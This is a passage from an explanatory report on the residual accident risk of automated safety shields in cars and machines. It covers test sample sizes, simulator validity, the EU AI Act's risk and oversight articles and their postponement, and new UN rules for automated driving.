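This saves about 299,000 hours but assumes most of what is in doubt. The staged hazards have to resemble the real ones in kind and proportion. Detecting 299 stopped cars on a dry track is little evidence of how a shield will perform on ice. The 29 people also have to be as unprepared as real drivers. The three limits cover only the simple estimate, so wrong releases and harmful interventions need separate tests. Showing that people wrongly release fewer than 0.1 per cent of correct blocks would take about 3,000 correct blocks without one wrong release.

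Simulation makes it practical to run many tests, but the simulator must also be verified. Wang and colleagues point out that a learned world model used as a test environment gives reliable results only to the extent that it is independent of the system under test and covers real conditions. If the simulator and the shield were trained on the same recordings, and none of them include black ice, the shield will pass every simulated test and the risk estimate will be too low.

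A practical programme would first use staged tests to find weak points and estimate the individual numbers, then count accidents and near misses in use. The fleet of 1,000 cars would reach 300,000 hours in 30 days, but it would drive those hours on public roads. If the estimate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour were right, it would have had about 11 accidents by then.

### What the law and the standards ask

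The EU's AI Act covers both residual risk and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the current Article 9, published on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". They must also test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The article doesn't specify values for these thresholds.

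Article 9 touches on interacting safeguards by requiring providers to consider how the Act's requirements, including human oversight, may interact when they apply together.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page, the article's oversight rules require a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, override its output, and stop it in a safe state with a button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which may leave room for a shield that a person can't overrule in the last second before a crash.

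Neither article applies yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in critical infrastructure;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

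Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

Even these dates apply only indirectly to most machines that use shields. Cars and aircraft belong to Section B of Annex I, where Articles 9 and 14 don't apply directly. Instead, the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules under the laws for those products. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes industrial robot arms, into the same section. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Commission can now set AI safety requirements under the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus requires it to do so, and the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

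A new UN regulation for driverless road vehicles is more specific. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, credible test environments, and continuous monitoring once the vehicles are in use (UN News, 2026).

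The January 2026 draft of a companion UN text also requires an automated system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. At a meeting in March, the co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. This approach suits systems whose failures nobody can list in advance, but it makes the quality of the approval depend on how hard the assessors question the manufacturer's assumptions, such as the value it uses for p.

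Compliance with these rules doesn't show that a machine's accident rate is below any particular figure. The provider or the assessor judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, and two assessors or providers could reach different conclusions from the same data. A working stop button doesn't show that a person will press it in time, or that the person and the shield won't both fail in fog. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the UN rules as a welcome beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

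Suppose a manufacturer's safety case gives the simple estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, using a human miss rate of 10 per cent from a laboratory study. On the road, in a tenth of the cases where the shield misses a hazard, the driver cannot see it either. In the rest, drivers who have come to trust the shield miss 50 per cent of the hazards. The rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.55 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than five times the figure in the safety case, before counting wrong releases or harmful interventions. The manufacturer could still have an audited management system, a tested override and a documented judgement that the risk is acceptable. It would discover the error only if its monitoring recorded how often drivers failed to act when the shield missed a hazard, or after enough accidents.
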